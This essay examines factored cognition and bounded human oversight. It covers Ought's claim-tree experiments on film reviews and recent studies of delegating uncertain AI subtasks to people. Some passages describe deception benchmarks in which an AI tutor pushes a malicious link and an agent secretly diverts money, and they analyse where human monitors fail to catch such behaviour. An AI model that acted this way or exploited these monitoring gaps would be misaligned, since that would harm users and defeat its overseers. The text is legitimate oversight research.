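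Christiano guessed that a set of 10⁸ possible messages would probably be safe and that 10³⁰ probably wouldn't be. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, there are 10⁸ possible two-word messages, and 10³⁰ allows messages of about seven words. Most combinations of words are meaningless, so a set of the same size could cover longer passages of normal English. Saunders puts the range at about 10 to 38 words, or a sentence or two. Ought's 400 characters, roughly 70 words, would be well above the level Christiano considered unsafe.

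A worker who sees so little is easier to imitate. In principle, someone could record her response to every message she might receive and replace her with the resulting table. At one minute per message, 10⁸ messages would take about 830 years of full-time work. A large organisation could do this, and a model could probably learn the responses from a small sample. Because the table gives the same responses they would, anyone who doubts that many copies of it could solve a problem together should equally doubt that low-bandwidth workers could.

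She may also be harder to manipulate. Some text, such as blackmail or a clever but misleading argument, could turn a worker against the purpose of the system, and she might then include the same text in her questions to others. If each worker independently has a 1 in 10,000 chance of coming across such a text, the chance that it reaches at least one of the 10,101 people in the tree from Ought's thought experiment is about 64%. If there are only 10⁸ possible messages, people have some hope of checking in advance that none of them has this effect, but nobody could check every document that a person might read in a day.

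The worker loses the ability to use knowledge that only works on the whole task. A translator who sees two words at a time can't choose a natural phrase for the sentence. Someone who sees a few dots of a photograph can't recognise a cat that she would recognise instantly in the full picture.

Christiano thinks that low-bandwidth workers could still identify the cat through a game, which Saunders quotes him describing, in which two players argue about what a picture shows. One says that it shows a cat because the animal has pointed ears. If challenged, she says that two lines meeting at an angle of 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get smaller until the players disagree about a single dot, which the judge is allowed to look at. Christiano believed that an honest player could win quite easily, but he had played only three informal rounds, which is very little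 evidence. Because the judge sees only that one dot, the players must also put into words what a person normally does without thinking.

For this reason, Saunders argues that a low-bandwidth system no longer learns to reason from people in the ordinary sense. People would first have to work out explicit rules for reasoning, which the system would then learn. Such rules are easy to get wrong. For example, a worker who has to find out what a user wants an AI to do might ask one worker what the user's values are and a second which action would be best according to those values. Even this reasonable-looking division can fail, because the second worker would look for the action that scores highest on an imperfect description of the user, who might strongly object to it. A person with more time and context could notice that the action was absurd.

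Saunders became more doubtful about the approach after realising that Christiano had low-bandwidth workers in mind. Experiments of the kind Ought was planning mostly test the high-bandwidth version, which Saunders still considers worth studying. If people with 15 minutes each can't solve a task by dividing it, people who see one sentence at a time won't be able to either. If the people with 15 minutes can solve it, somebody would still have to divide each 15-minute piece until every part fitted into a sentence or two.

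## Judging one step of an argument without seeing the rest

Ought tried a text game similar to Christiano's picture game, in which a judge had to settle a dispute about something she could barely see. Ought's *What we do and why* (2019) describes a version in which the judge had to decide what a music reviewer thought of an album. She could read at most 650 characters, so she never saw the whole review. Two experts had read all of it. One answered honestly, and the other tried to trick her into accepting a plausible but wrong answer. The judge could ask up to six questions, and a new judge with the same limits then had to decide which expert had answered each question honestly. Neither expert could misquote the review.

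Until March 2019, Ought's workers divided tasks in order to do them. They then switched to dividing the work of checking an answer, which is often easier than producing one, as with a Sudoku. In this approach, which Ought calls factored evaluation, separate people each judge one step of an argument.

The game didn't show that such judges could reliably find the honest answer. Even Ought's staff found it hard to invent good questions, and skilled participants still misread things. The trees also grew too large. In one extreme case, 22 people spent more than two months on a tree with 42 subquestions without answering the root question. Ought decided to start again with small trees, devise the strategies itself and give each step to several people.

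### Claim trees about film reviews

Ought's *Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (2020) reports the experiment that followed. An expert read a review by the film critic Roger Ebert and wrote a root claim about it, such as that the film takes a progressive stance on gender relations. She had to be at least 90% sure that the claim was true, or equally sure that it was false. She then built a case for it, whether or not she believed it. In the fullest version, several subclaims supported the root claim, and short quotes from the review supported each subclaim. Ought calls this structure a claim tree.

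A second expert read the same review and challenged each step with rebuttal quotes. A quote might show that the review didn't support a claim, or that the first expert had taken something out of context. The second expert couldn't explain anything in her own words.

Some judges received the root claim with its subclaims and the rebuttals, and estimated how likely the root claim was if all the subclaims were true. Others received one subclaim with the quotes for and against it, and estimated how likely the subclaim was given those quotes. None of them saw the review or the rest of the tree. At least four people judged each step, each giving a probability from 0% to 100%.

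Ought judged the whole tree by a weakest-link rule, which rejects an argument if judges find any one of its steps invalid. Each added step is therefore another chance to reject a true claim by mistake.

Ought tested each root claim at three depths. At depth 0, judges saw only the claim. At depth 1, they also saw up to 200 characters of quotes supporting it and 200 characters of rebuttals. Depth 2 added the subclaims, so different people judged different steps.

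### Results at three depths

Ought collected 2,722 judgments and analysed 49 trees, 24 with true root claims and 25 with false ones. At depth 2, a tree averaged about four steps and 32 judgments.

Judges who saw only the root claim could not tell whether it was true. Their median answer was 50% for both true and false claims, and when they had to choose, they got 20 of 51 right. Any success at the other depths therefore came from the arguments, not from guesses about what a film review was likely to say.

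| | Depth 0 | Depth 1 | Depth 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| True claims accepted | 2 of 25 | 9 of 25 | 10 of 24 |
| False claims accepted | 0 of 26 | 2 of 26 | 1 of 25 |
| Precision (share of accepted claims that were true) | 1.00 | 0.82 | 0.91 |
| Recall (share of true claims accepted) | 0.08 | 0.36 | 0.42 |
| Accuracy | 0.55 | 0.65 | 0.69 |

The counts for depths 0 and 1 add up to 51 trees, apparently because they include two that Ought otherwise left out for having too few judgments.

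Ought cared most about precision, since it considered accepting a false claim the worse error. The judges' precision was 0.91, but they accepted only 11 claims, 10 of which were true. Accepting one more false claim would have lowered it to 0.83, and the exact 95% confidence interval runs from about 59% to nearly 100%. The judges also rejected more than half of the true claims.

The results at depths 1 and 2 differ by only two or three trees, and Ought says its results don't show that the depths differ significantly. Some judges at depth 2 also had more to read, up to 400 characters of subclaims as well as the rebuttals, although part of that was standard wording. The experiment therefore gives no good evidence that dividing an argument further helps, which is the most important thing to show about factored evaluation.

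These are also the best figures Ought could get from the data. To combine several people's answers into one verdict on a step, it had to choose a percentile and a threshold. Suppose four judges give a step 25%, 60%, 70% and 80% (invented numbers). The 25th percentile is about 51%, so the step passes with a threshold of 50%. The median is 65%, so the step fails with a threshold of 75%. Ought chose the percentile and threshold separately for each depth, after seeing the judgments, to get the highest recall with precision above 0.80.

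Other settings did much worse at depth 2. With the 25th percentile and a threshold of 50%, precision fell to 0.60 and accuracy to 0.59. With the median and a threshold of 75%, the judges accepted only a quarter of the true claims, and their accuracy was 0.55, compared with 0.51 for calling every claim false.

The best setting for depth 2 used the 1st percentile and a threshold of 23%. With seven or eight judgments per step, the 1st percentile is almost exactly the lowest judgment, so a single very doubtful judge could usually get the whole tree rejected. This probably worked because the judges tended to believe what they read. For most steps, their average answer was above 50%, even when the expert had written the claim to be false. Averaging more answers wouldn't have removed this tendency.

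Checking in steps may also make people more likely to reject what they read. In *Fine-Grained Appropriate Reliance* (2025), an experiment with 233 participants, those who worked through the intermediate steps of an AI's advice did worse than a control group on the seven tasks where the advice was right, and about as well or better on the three where it was misleading. But they could see all the steps, so the difference can't be due to seeing only part of the argument.

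### A quote that the rest of the review refutes

One of Ought's false claims was that a film features a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotes, taken from a review of the film, were "activists are rich kids angry at their parents" and "becomes a movie about slumming brats". The words "kids" and "brats" make the claim fairly plausible to someone who sees only the quotes. But the rest of the review makes clear that the reviewer was describing immature adults in their twenties. For example, it mentions that one member of the group is a college graduate.

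Ought found the same pattern in many trees. If S is the claim, q the quote and t the whole review, then

P(S | q) > 0.6, but P(S | q, t) < 0.1.

A judge who is asked how likely the claim is, given the quotes, may be correct to answer 60%. A more careful judge with the same page might give the same answer, and with a threshold of 50% the step would pass.

The rebuttal quotes were supposed to prevent this, but the second expert could quote only 200 characters. Sometimes 300 would have been enough. In other cases, the evidence was scattered through a review of perhaps 5,000 characters, and no short passage could counter the misleading quote.

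*Towards Effective Extraction and Evaluation of Factual Claims* (2025) proposes that missing context matters only if adding it would change the verdict. *Who is the Agent to Blame?* (2026) treats a snippet that has lost necessary context as a separate type of error, and looks for it by checking whether the source document supports the whole snippet. Both tests require a person or model to consult the context. A bounded judge can't do that, so another worker would have to check the context before the quote reached her.

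When a claim's quotes support it poorly, the source may still contain better ones. In *Verifiable by Construction*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had language models answer 222 invented clinical questions and back up each claim with exact quotes from medical guidelines. Claude Opus 5 supplied exact quotes for 98% of its claims, but the quotes fully supported only 37.1% of them. When the researchers searched the same guideline sections for better quotes, the figure rose to 85.1%. Another language model judged the support, and guidelines state their recommendations far more directly than Ebert stated his opinions. Still, much of the problem in that study was the choice of quotes, which a better tree builder could fix.

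### Missing evidence that judges overlooked

In another tree, the root claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had spread around the world despite a ban in China. The subclaims were that the reviewer emphasised the film's political statements about Chinese history, emphasised its criticism of Chinese Communism, described its politically charged reception, and was excited that it was spreading despite the ban.

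None of this establishes that the reviewer was glad that the political statement in particular was spreading, though it all sounds like support. The reviewer was excited about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap, and the second expert couldn't point it out because no quote from the review could show that a step was missing from someone's argument.

The judges could have rejected this step without the review by comparing the fourth subclaim with the root claim, both of which were on the page. More context might still have helped them notice the problem.

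Park, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *Critical or Compliant?*, found the same weakness in people who saw a complete argument. They gave each of 800 participants an AI's reasoning about the morality of a situation, presented in a picture and a short text, and asked whether the reasoning contained an error. Participants flagged contradictions 69.0% of the time and invented details 66.3% of the time, but missing premises or steps only 39.4% of the time. They also flagged 15.5% of arguments with no deliberate error, so general suspicion probably accounts for some of the 39.4%. Some participants may also have noticed the missing step but thought it too obvious to mention. Even so, the result suggests that narrow views weren't the only cause of Ought's problem.

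More specific instructions might help. When Park and colleagues gave language models the same task with a general question about errors, the models found 31% of the omissions. With a description of the possible error types, they found 79%, and false alarms on sound arguments stayed at 20%. With a prompt aimed at omissions, they found 90% but raised false alarms on half of the sound arguments. People may respond differently, but a similar rise in false alarms would be a problem for any system with a weakest-link rule, where one false alarm is enough to reject a true claim.

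### Errors by judges and errors by tree builders

Ought examined the errors in depth-2 trees under one of the weaker settings, the 25th percentile with a threshold of 50%. It counted nine false claims that the judges accepted and 12 true claims that they rejected. (The precision it reports for this setting implies eight false acceptances, not nine.) A tree could fail for several reasons, so the numbers below overlap. Ought supplied the reasons and counts, and the last column sorts them roughly by where the error began.

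| Error | Reason | Trees | Where it started |
|---|---|---|---|
| False claim accepted | Judges overlooked the absence of key evidence | 8 | Judge |
| False claim accepted | A single step was too complex | 8 | Division of the argument |
| False claim accepted | The evidence was ambiguous or figurative | 3 | Narrow view |
| False claim accepted | The root claim wasn't necessarily false | 3 | Tree builder |
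| False claim accepted | The rebuttals were poorly chosen | 2 | Second expert |
| True claim rejected | The evidence was ambiguous or indirect | 6 | Narrow view |
| True claim rejected | The truth of the root claim was ambiguous | 5 | Tree builder |
| True claim rejected | The tree didn't give clear enough evidence | 3 | Tree builder |
| True claim rejected | A claim was ambiguous or poorly defined | 3 | Tree builder |
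| True claim rejected | The subclaims were too specific | 3 | Tree builder |

Indirect evidence makes true claims hard to judge, much as misleading quotes do for false ones. In one film review, a long paragraph describes a decent woman putting up with one indignity after another. The paragraph as a whole makes the film sound good, but the reviewer never says so in any single sentence. An honest expert who has to support a claim about the film's quality with a few short quotes will find little to quote, and a judge who rejects the step may be responding sensibly to weak evidence.

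Ought lists the trees by number, so readers can see which reasons occurred together. Mistakes in building the tree contributed to eight of the 12 rejections of true claims. Two more had a root claim whose truth was unclear. Indirect evidence was the only reason listed for one, and the last isn't in the table. Better trees would therefore probably have prevented many of these rejections without any change in how much the judges saw.

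The false acceptances appear to have different causes. In five of the nine, Ought blamed only overlooked gaps and complex steps, not the root claim or the rebuttals. Careful tree building could simplify the steps, but someone would still have to notice the gaps. Ought inferred these causes afterward from a handful of trees, so the breakdown is only rough.

Ought's main remedy for false acceptances was to let the second expert make her own claims, supported by quotes and open to rebuttal. In the first example, she could then have written that one of the activists had finished college. Ought also suggested simpler steps and better training for judges. To avoid rejecting true claims, it wanted several people to check each root claim before anyone built a tree, and it wanted more depth where the evidence was indirect.

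Ought hadn't tested any of these remedies when it published the results. Simpler steps and rebuttals of rebuttals would also make the trees larger, and large trees had stopped the earlier game from finishing. Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments* (2020) announced the results. A reader, Wei Dai, later commented on it that the results did not seem very conclusive and that he could find no later update.

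The choice of claims also limits the experiment. Ought employees who knew the experiment's purpose wrote the claims and the trees, and they chose claims that suited trees of depth 2. Most claims about a text, let alone about the safety of an AI system, would be harder to support in so few steps.

### Why judges of the same step disagree

Ought found that people looking at the same claim and the same evidence often gave very different probabilities. It had expected to need several judges per step, but only to even out occasional mistakes. It thought the task might not have been clear enough to the judges, and suggested trying something simpler, such as arguments about arithmetic.

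But clearer instructions and trained judges don't guarantee agreement. The closest recent parallel is *Support Evaluation for the TREC 2024 RAG Track* (Thakur, Pradeep and colleagues, 2025), in which trained judges compared one sentence of an AI's answer with one passage it cited, typically 500 to 1,000 characters long. They chose from only three ratings, which were full, partial or no support. Their ratings matched those of the language model GPT-4o 56% of the time, compared with about 34% expected by chance.

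A second person then judged 537 of the same pairs. Agreement between the two people, measured by Cohen's kappa, was only 0.07, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. The second person agreed more with GPT-4o, at 0.27. Thakur and colleagues did this to examine disagreements between people and the model, so agreement on ordinary pairs may be higher. But the result suggests that Ought's trouble wasn't limited to film reviews or percentages.

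Showing people the whole argument doesn't make them agree on its important parts either. In *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?*, Lim, Shin and Hong (2026) showed 50 people complete chains of reasoning in six formats and asked which step led most directly to the answer. Agreement ranged from 0.11 to 0.37 on a similar scale. People also raised more false alarms when the reasoning consisted of ordered subproblems (20.8%) than when it was a plain sequence of steps (7.7%), though with so few participants, that could be a difference of three false alarms.

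Extra judges help only with some disagreements. In *Human-AI Complementarity* (2025), Jain, Bridgers and colleagues asked 475 people whether individual sentences from AI answers were accurate, and let them search the web. Individual ratings were right 75.1% of the time and majority votes 80.6%, so voting removed about a fifth of the errors. In *VeriTrail* (2025), hired annotators checked single claims against nine or ten articles. The paper attributes some of their disagreements to mistakes and others to reasonable differences in how they read the claim or the evidence. Voting can correct a careless reading, but it can't show which of two reasonable readings the claim's writer meant.

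*Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026) expects this problem to persist in the oversight of fuzzy tasks, which lack clear criteria for success and on which competent people may disagree. Dividing such a task can leave pieces that are also fuzzy, such as judging how relevant a particular experiment is to whether an AI agent is scheming against its overseers. The paper argues that division is still useful if each piece is easier to judge correctly than the whole, but how far that holds for AI alignment research is, in its view, an open question. Ought's experiment can't show whether the pieces are easier to judge than the whole even for film reviews, because no group of judges read the whole review and judged the root claim directly.

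## When an AI divides the task and gives people the uncertain pieces

Ought's staff built the claim trees about film reviews, and many of the errors came from how they built them. A language model could instead divide the task, answer most of the pieces, and leave people only the ones it was unsure about. Xu, Dahmani and colleagues (2026) called this subtask delegation in *Toward Human-AI Complementarity Across Diverse Tasks* and tested it with GPT-5-mini, a smaller version of OpenAI's GPT-5.

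Suppose the question is who won the US presidential election in the year Nancy Pelosi was born (the division and the confidence figures here are invented).

1. The model divides the question into subtasks. It needs the year of her birth and the winner of that year's election.
2. It answers each subtask and gives its confidence from 0 to 1. It might answer "1940" with a confidence of 0.7 and "Franklin Roosevelt" with 0.95.
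3. Every subtask with a confidence below 0.8 goes to a person. She has to answer the one about the year, and can search the web to do so. She may also change the other answer, but doesn't have to.
4. The model combines all the answers into a final one, which nobody reviews.

The real questions had nearly nine subtasks on average, and people had to answer fewer than two of them. The model's average confidence was 0.94 on the subtasks it kept and 0.55 on those it gave to people.

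Xu and colleagues write in one place that participants saw the model's proposed answers and in another that they worked without them, but the appendix describes and pictures an interface that showed the answers. Every subtask came with the model's answer and a confidence indicator, which was green if the model was confident and orange if it needed help. A person with an uncertain subtask therefore saw the answer she was supposed to confirm or replace. She also saw the original question and the other subtasks, which is far more context than a bounded worker gets in one of Ought's trees.

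### Fewer right answers than people working alone

The study used 1,886 questions from nine existing tests. More than 420 people without special expertise, recruited online, answered them unaided. Xu and colleagues then dropped one test that the model had almost mastered and used 40% of the remaining questions to tune their methods. On the other 952 questions, the participants' majority vote was right 49.9% of the time, compared with 68.9% for GPT-5-mini.

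They tried delegation only on the 191 questions where the model was least confident, chosen separately within each test. Fifty-nine people took part. The table covers the 122 of these questions not used for tuning, and shows numbers of right answers, converted from the paper's percentages. People's scores are based on majority votes. In the fifth column, people answered the whole question after seeing the model's two most likely answers.

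| Test | Questions | People alone | Model alone | People shown two answers | Delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FACTS Search (facts to look up) | 20 | 9 | 6 | 6 | 11 |
| QuALITY (long stories) | 16 | 6 | 10 | 9 | 10 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert questions) | 11 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 2 |
| GPQA Diamond (graduate-level science) | 12 | 6 | 4 | 6 | 1 |
| BIG-Bench (puzzles and reasoning) | 46 | 13 | 12 | 11 | 12 |
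| Three tests of spotting deception | 17 | 9 | 14 | 13 | 0 |
| All | 122 | 43 | 46 | 47 | 36 |

Delegation produced seven fewer correct answers than people working alone, and ten fewer than the model. Xu and colleagues emphasise its gains over unaided people of 10 percentage points on FACTS Search (two questions), 25 on QuALITY (four questions) and 18 on Humanity's Last Exam (two questions). The loss on GPQA Diamond was 41.7 points (five questions).

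They also report that delegation was significantly more accurate than either people or the model. That result is for a combined system that chose between the delegated answer and the model's own answer based on confidence. With majority votes, the combined system got only two more questions right than the model alone, and the difference wasn't significant.

### What people contributed to the gains

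On QuALITY, only 0.5% of the subtasks went to people. This part of the study had 30 questions with about seven subtasks each, so 0.5% is a single subtask. Participants could also change the model's other answers, but Xu and colleagues don't report how often they did.

In Xu and colleagues' study, the model answered nearly all the subtasks and wrote the final answers, and delegation got exactly as many questions right as the model alone. The gain most likely arose because the comparison was between people's answers and answers that came mostly from the model, though the researchers think the division helped by directing attention to the relevant passages. They didn't test a version in which the model divided each question, answered every subtask and combined the answers by itself, so they couldn't find out whether people added anything.

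FACTS Search is better evidence for delegation, because people had to answer almost half of the subtasks. When questions were left undivided, the only ones that people got right and the model got wrong were simple lookups, such as naming the oldest film that Catherine Deneuve produced. The model did better on questions that required several facts in a row. Dividing such a question turns it into separate lookups, which people do well. This would explain why delegation beat both people and the model, though 20 questions are too few to be sure.

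The two successes on Humanity's Last Exam came on obscure questions about a note in a Scarlatti sonata and the permeability of textiles. The paper's table shows that people who saw two suggested answers did as well on this test as those using delegation, although Xu and colleagues write that only delegation scored above zero.

Delegation got only one GPQA Diamond question right, which was about a multi-step chemical synthesis. Most of the others required people to weigh several constraints together, such as a molecule's spectrum and its symmetry. On some of these questions, the model was at least 90% confident in every subtask and sent none to a person, but its final answer was wrong. The score of people working alone may be a little too high, because the right answer was always listed first. Participants picked the first option 38% of the time on this test and 21% on others. Xu and colleagues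 treat this as a sign of bias, but people who knew some of the answers would also have picked the first option more often.

### The missing question about deception

In the deception tests, people read a conversation between a user and an AI assistant and decided whether the assistant's behaviour was suspicious. Xu and colleagues report a gain of zero from delegation on these tests, but their appendix shows that delegation got none of the 17 questions right, while people alone got 9 and the model got 14.

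This happened because of how the model had divided the questions. In one conversation, an AI tutor tried to get the user to click a malicious link while they talked about gardening. The model produced ten subtasks about weeds, ground cover and keeping cats away. In another, an AI agent secretly moved money to an unauthorised account, and the model produced 14 subtasks about things such as spreadsheet columns and payment checks. In neither case did the model include a subtask to check whether the AI was doing anything suspicious.

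Random guessing would have got about half of these yes-or-no questions right. Getting all 17 wrong suggests that the final answers often didn't address the question, or that the default answer was "no" and every conversation was deceptive.

The confidence rule couldn't help, because the model's confidence in an answer about weeds doesn't indicate whether weeds matter. Confidence was high for nearly all the subtasks the model had created, so only 4% went to people in the test that included the gardening conversation, and only 2.3% in the test with the unauthorised payment. The participants could see the original question, but none of their subtasks let them answer it. A bounded worker who saw only the subtask about cats would not have known that anyone suspected the assistant.

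Xu and colleagues suggest telling the model what kind of task it is dividing, so that the question for each part of a conversation is whether the assistant's behaviour fits its stated goal. They also suggest giving people the whole conversation with suspicious passages highlighted, which would hardly divide it at all.

### People who see the model's suggestions

Another 46 people saw the model's two most likely answers to each low-confidence question, with a short explanation of each answer. The share of correct individual answers rose from 28.4% to 38.3%, just above the model's 37.7%. Majority votes got only four more questions right.

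Participants benefited mostly on questions the model got right, where their accuracy rose from 43.5% to 60.9%. On questions the model got wrong, their accuracy rose from 19.3% to 24.6%, which could easily be chance. They adopted a suggestion 77% of the time when the model was right and 61% when it was wrong. They also tended to favour the first suggestion, even when the second was correct.

Xu and colleagues call this over-reliance and report that delegation avoided it. People in the delegation group saw the model's answers, although the paper explains the difference by claiming that they didn't. The difference comes largely from the deception tests, where the model was usually right and delegation was always wrong. The paper's tables are detailed enough to recalculate the figures without those tests.

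| Individual answers that were right, without the deception tests | Where the model was right | Where the model was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| People alone | 38% | 19% |
| People shown two answers | 59% | 22% |
| Delegation | 52% | 21% |

Delegation now has the same pattern as the two suggested answers, with a large gain where the model was right and almost none where it was wrong. The first column covers only 32 questions, so the exact figures are uncertain. The pattern doesn't prove that the model's answers persuaded anyone, because most of them went into the final answer without anyone needing to act.

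Under a stricter test used by Jain and colleagues, people over-rely on assistance if they do worse with it than without it on cases the AI gets wrong. By that test, the two suggested answers caused no measurable over-reliance in Xu and colleagues' study. But they also didn't help people catch the model's mistakes, which is what an overseer most needs to do.

### Sending whole questions to people

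Confidence can also decide who answers an undivided question. If A is the model's accuracy, g the share of questions on which a person's right answer replaces a wrong one from the model, and l the share on which the opposite happens, then the accuracy of the combination is

A + g − l.

People can therefore be useful even when they are much less accurate than the model overall, if they make different mistakes and the rule picks out the questions they answer better than the model does.

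People and the model made somewhat different mistakes. In one of the deception tests, people were better at noticing an assistant that was coaxing out a researcher's email address, while the model was better at noticing suspicious links. In all, Xu and colleagues found that people were right and the model was wrong on 85 of the 952 test questions. A perfect rule for choosing between their answers would have raised accuracy from 68.9% to 77.8%.

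Their best rule reached 69.3%, a net gain of four questions. They estimate that their study had a 5.4% chance of detecting a true gain of that size, barely more than the 5% chance of a false alarm if there were no gain. So they can't tell whether the combination helped.

The rule sent only nine of the 85 questions to people. The model's average confidence was about 65% on the 85 and 52% on the questions that both the model and people got wrong. Giving people the questions the model is least certain about will therefore often give them ones they can't answer either. On the deception tests, the model was as confident when it was wrong as when it was right.

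Jain and colleagues had more success with a similar rule in their experiment on fact-checking sentences from AI answers. An AI checker that could search the web judged 87.7% of the 1,918 sentences correctly, compared with 80.6% for people's majority votes. The researchers ran the checker 50 times on each sentence and used the share of runs that agreed as its confidence.

On the 280 sentences where confidence was 62% or lower, the checker was right 60.5% of the time and people 71.3%. Using people's verdicts only for these sentences raised total accuracy by (280 / 1,918) × (71.3 − 60.5), or about 1.6 points, to 89.3%. Jain and colleagues chose the 62% threshold because it was among those that worked best on the same sentences, so the gain might be a little smaller on new ones.

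People then received different kinds of help with the uncertain sentences. The most useful was the evidence the checker had found, without its reasoning or verdict. With this evidence, accuracy rose from 71.3% to 79.3% where the checker was right, and didn't fall where it was wrong. When people also saw the reasoning and verdict, they reached about 85% where the checker was right, but did significantly worse than unaided people where it was wrong.

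When people were given evidence, the combination reached 91.3% accuracy. Some of them had taken part in earlier rounds, so practice may account for part of the improvement. In a later round, people working without help judged 82.7% of all the sentences correctly, up from 75.1% in the first round. Evidence no longer improved their accuracy on the uncertain sentences, and showing them the checker's full reasoning, verdict and confidence lowered it.

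The two studies probably got different results largely because their tasks differed. Someone with a search engine can check a sentence in a few minutes, even if an AI found it difficult, but many of the questions in the other study were beyond both the model and the participants. The fact-checking result is encouraging for a bounded worker because a single sentence is a small piece of a longer answer. However, the fact-checkers also saw the conversation the sentence came from and could look up whatever they needed.

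### The same methods with newer models

*Towards Human-AI Complementarity for AI Safety* (Shi, Christ and colleagues, 2026) tested a revised form of delegation with Gemini 3 Flash, a newer model from Google. This time the model stated the purpose of the whole task and explained why each subtask mattered, and people could review the final answer. The study was much larger, with 3,957 questions and 416 participants. Its evidence isn't fully independent, because Rishub Jain led this study and the one with GPT-5-mini, and was joint first author of the fact-checking study.

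Delegation no longer scored zero on deception. On SHADE-Arena, the test that had included the unauthorised payment, it got 71.7% right, compared with about 61% for people alone. But Gemini alone also got 71.7%, so people may have added nothing. On Liars' Bench, another deception test, delegation got 48%, which is no better than chance. People alone got 46.9% and Gemini alone got 42.6%.

Across all the tests, majority votes with delegation were right 64.5% of the time, two points above the rate for majority votes of people alone. People's accuracy rose by 11.5 points where Gemini was right but fell from 36.2% to 21.8% where it was wrong, which is over-reliance even by the strict definition. Each kind of help had its own study, and Shi and colleagues can't show that people were assigned to the studies at random, so some of the difference may come from who took part.

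On a test of cultural knowledge, Gemini filled in 96% of the subtasks and left none for the participant in 86.5% of sessions. Delegation scored 76.7% and people alone scored 80.4%, so the earlier gain on FACTS Search didn't recur. That comparison includes easier questions as well as those the model was unsure about, and the model that prepared the subtasks couldn't search the web.

In one FACTS Search question, people had to identify a Danish film director from the number of years between his birth and the births of two other people. Gemini's final answer, Nicolas Winding Refn, was correct, but the participants saw only its subtasks. Each of the three subtasks started from a different fact that Gemini had filled in, and each led to a different wrong director. Someone given only one of them would have been even less likely to notice that its fact didn't lead to the right director.

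Choosing between people and models didn't become easier. People were right and Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6 was wrong on 12.7% of the questions. Yet across 260 combinations of test, confidence measure and type of help, even the best rules for choosing between people and a model averaged 0.3 points below whichever was better alone. Shi and colleagues also tried instructions based on the earlier study, such as sending social manipulation to people and technical threats to the model. These instructions worked no better on the new tests than always using the model, so the earlier differences between people's mistakes and the model's may not be a reliable guide to new tasks.

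Stronger models than these are now available. They will probably divide questions more sensibly and make fewer mistakes, but people may find the remaining mistakes harder to catch, especially if the model is confident about them. Shi and colleagues chose tests on which their screening model scored below 70%, and they rejected several tests of monitoring AI systems because models already scored above 95%. The rise from 8.9% to 12.7% in the share of questions that only people got right therefore doesn't show that people are becoming more useful.

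## Revising the division while the work is under way

In the studies of subtask delegation, the model listed its subtasks before anyone had answered one, and many human plans are made the same way. Whoever divides the task has to guess which questions will matter, and the first answers may show that the guess was wrong. The worker who discovers this is often near the bottom of the tree, with no way to tell the people who could change the plan. Since she can't see the other pieces, she may not realise that her discovery affects them.

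### A trial that changed its main outcome

Suppose the root question is whether a new drug for knee arthritis worked in one trial (the trial and its numbers are invented). The first worker divides the question by outcome. She asks what the drug did to patients' pain, how it changed the distance they could walk, and what side effects they had. She attaches a pointer to the published report to each subquestion. Her rule for combining the replies is that the drug worked if the trial's main outcome improved and the side effects were mild.

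The worker on pain reads in the report that pain was the main outcome. Pain fell by 12 points more with the drug than with a placebo, on a 100-point scale, with a p-value of 0.03. The worker on side effects finds only mild ones. The worker on walking wants to know how the researchers measured distance, so she opens the trial's public registration, which they filed before recruiting anyone. She finds that walking distance was originally the main outcome, and that the researchers replaced it with pain after the last patient had finished. Patients on the drug gained 8 metres more than those on the placebo, but the 95% confidence interval runs from −10 to 26, so the drug may have had no effect on walking distance.

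This matters because a trial that measures many outcomes will often show an improvement in one by chance. If researchers test a useless drug on eight unrelated outcomes, each with a 5% chance of a false positive, the chance of at least one false positive is 1 − 0.95⁸, or about 34%. Researchers who choose their main outcome after seeing the results can pick one that improved by chance. These researchers may have had a better reason for their choice, but somebody should find out before relying on the result for pain.

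Under a fixed plan, the worker on walking returns the 8 metres and the interval, because that is what she was asked for. If there is room, she can add that walking used to be the main outcome. But the worker who combines the answers can't order another check, and she thinks she already knows from the reply about pain which outcome was the main one, so she may well ignore the remark and conclude that the drug worked.

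If the plan allows clarifying questions, the worker assigned to walking can ask which outcome should count as the main one. Under the rule Ought prefers, a new worker opens the root page to reply, and so learns about the change of outcome. But she might answer only that the distance is all anyone needs. The exchange helps only if she may also change the plan, for instance by adding a subquestion about when and why the researchers switched outcomes.

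In a third kind of plan, the first question is which approach to take. Someone who knows about clinical trials might recommend comparing the registration with the published report before looking at any results. That comparison would reveal the change before anyone had written a question about pain. Someone who knows nothing about trials might recommend dividing the question by outcome, and the work would go on as before.

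When the discovery comes late, the workers can still keep much of what they have finished.

| Piece of work | After the discovery |
|---|---|
| Effect on pain | The 12 points stand, but someone must reassess how much they prove |
| Effect on walking | The figures stand and now describe the planned main outcome |
| Side effects | The answer stands |
| Reason for the change and its date | Someone must look into this for the first time |
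| Combined answer | Someone must write it, or write it again |

An answer remains usable if its question is still the right one and nothing it relied on has changed. Ought's rule of reusing an action only for an identical page has a similar effect. The page on side effects hasn't changed, so its answer can be reused. The page on pain changes once it includes the news about the registration, so a person has to look at it again. If another tree has already counted this trial as a success, someone must correct that too.

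If every visit to a page takes ten minutes, the fixed plan takes 50 minutes for its five visits and gives an answer that nobody should trust. If the workers revise the plan before combining the answers, they need three more visits: one to reply to the clarifying question and change the plan, one to investigate the registration, and one to reassess pain. That brings the total to 80 minutes. Asking about the approach first also takes 80 minutes, because it adds a visit to ask, one to answer and one to check the registration, so it saves no time in a tree this small. But asking first adds the same amount of time however large the tree is, while a late change takes longer with every finished answer that someone has to reassess.

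### Questions about method and where they stop

Ought thought that reasoning about method was in some ways the most important kind of reasoning in a tree of workers. It didn't expect very good answers from a tree that relied on each worker's first idea of how to divide a problem.

But a question about method can be as hard as the question it is meant to help answer. So can a question about how to choose the method, and so on, and Ought accepted this regress.

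The budget puts one limit on the regress, because each worker has less time to pass on than she received. It's also possible to compare costs and benefits. Suppose a question about method costs c minutes and has a probability p of leading to a better division, which would save R minutes of wasted work. It is worth asking if

pR > c.

If c is 20 minutes and R is 60 minutes, the chance p of finding a better division has to be above one in three for the question to be worth asking. In a tree where a bad division would waste 100 hours, a chance of one in 300 is enough. The case for such questions is much stronger in the enormous trees Ought had in mind than in a small team, although nobody knows p or R beforehand. At some level, a person has to answer from her own experience or follow a written procedure. If she has neither, asking her a more general question doesn't help.

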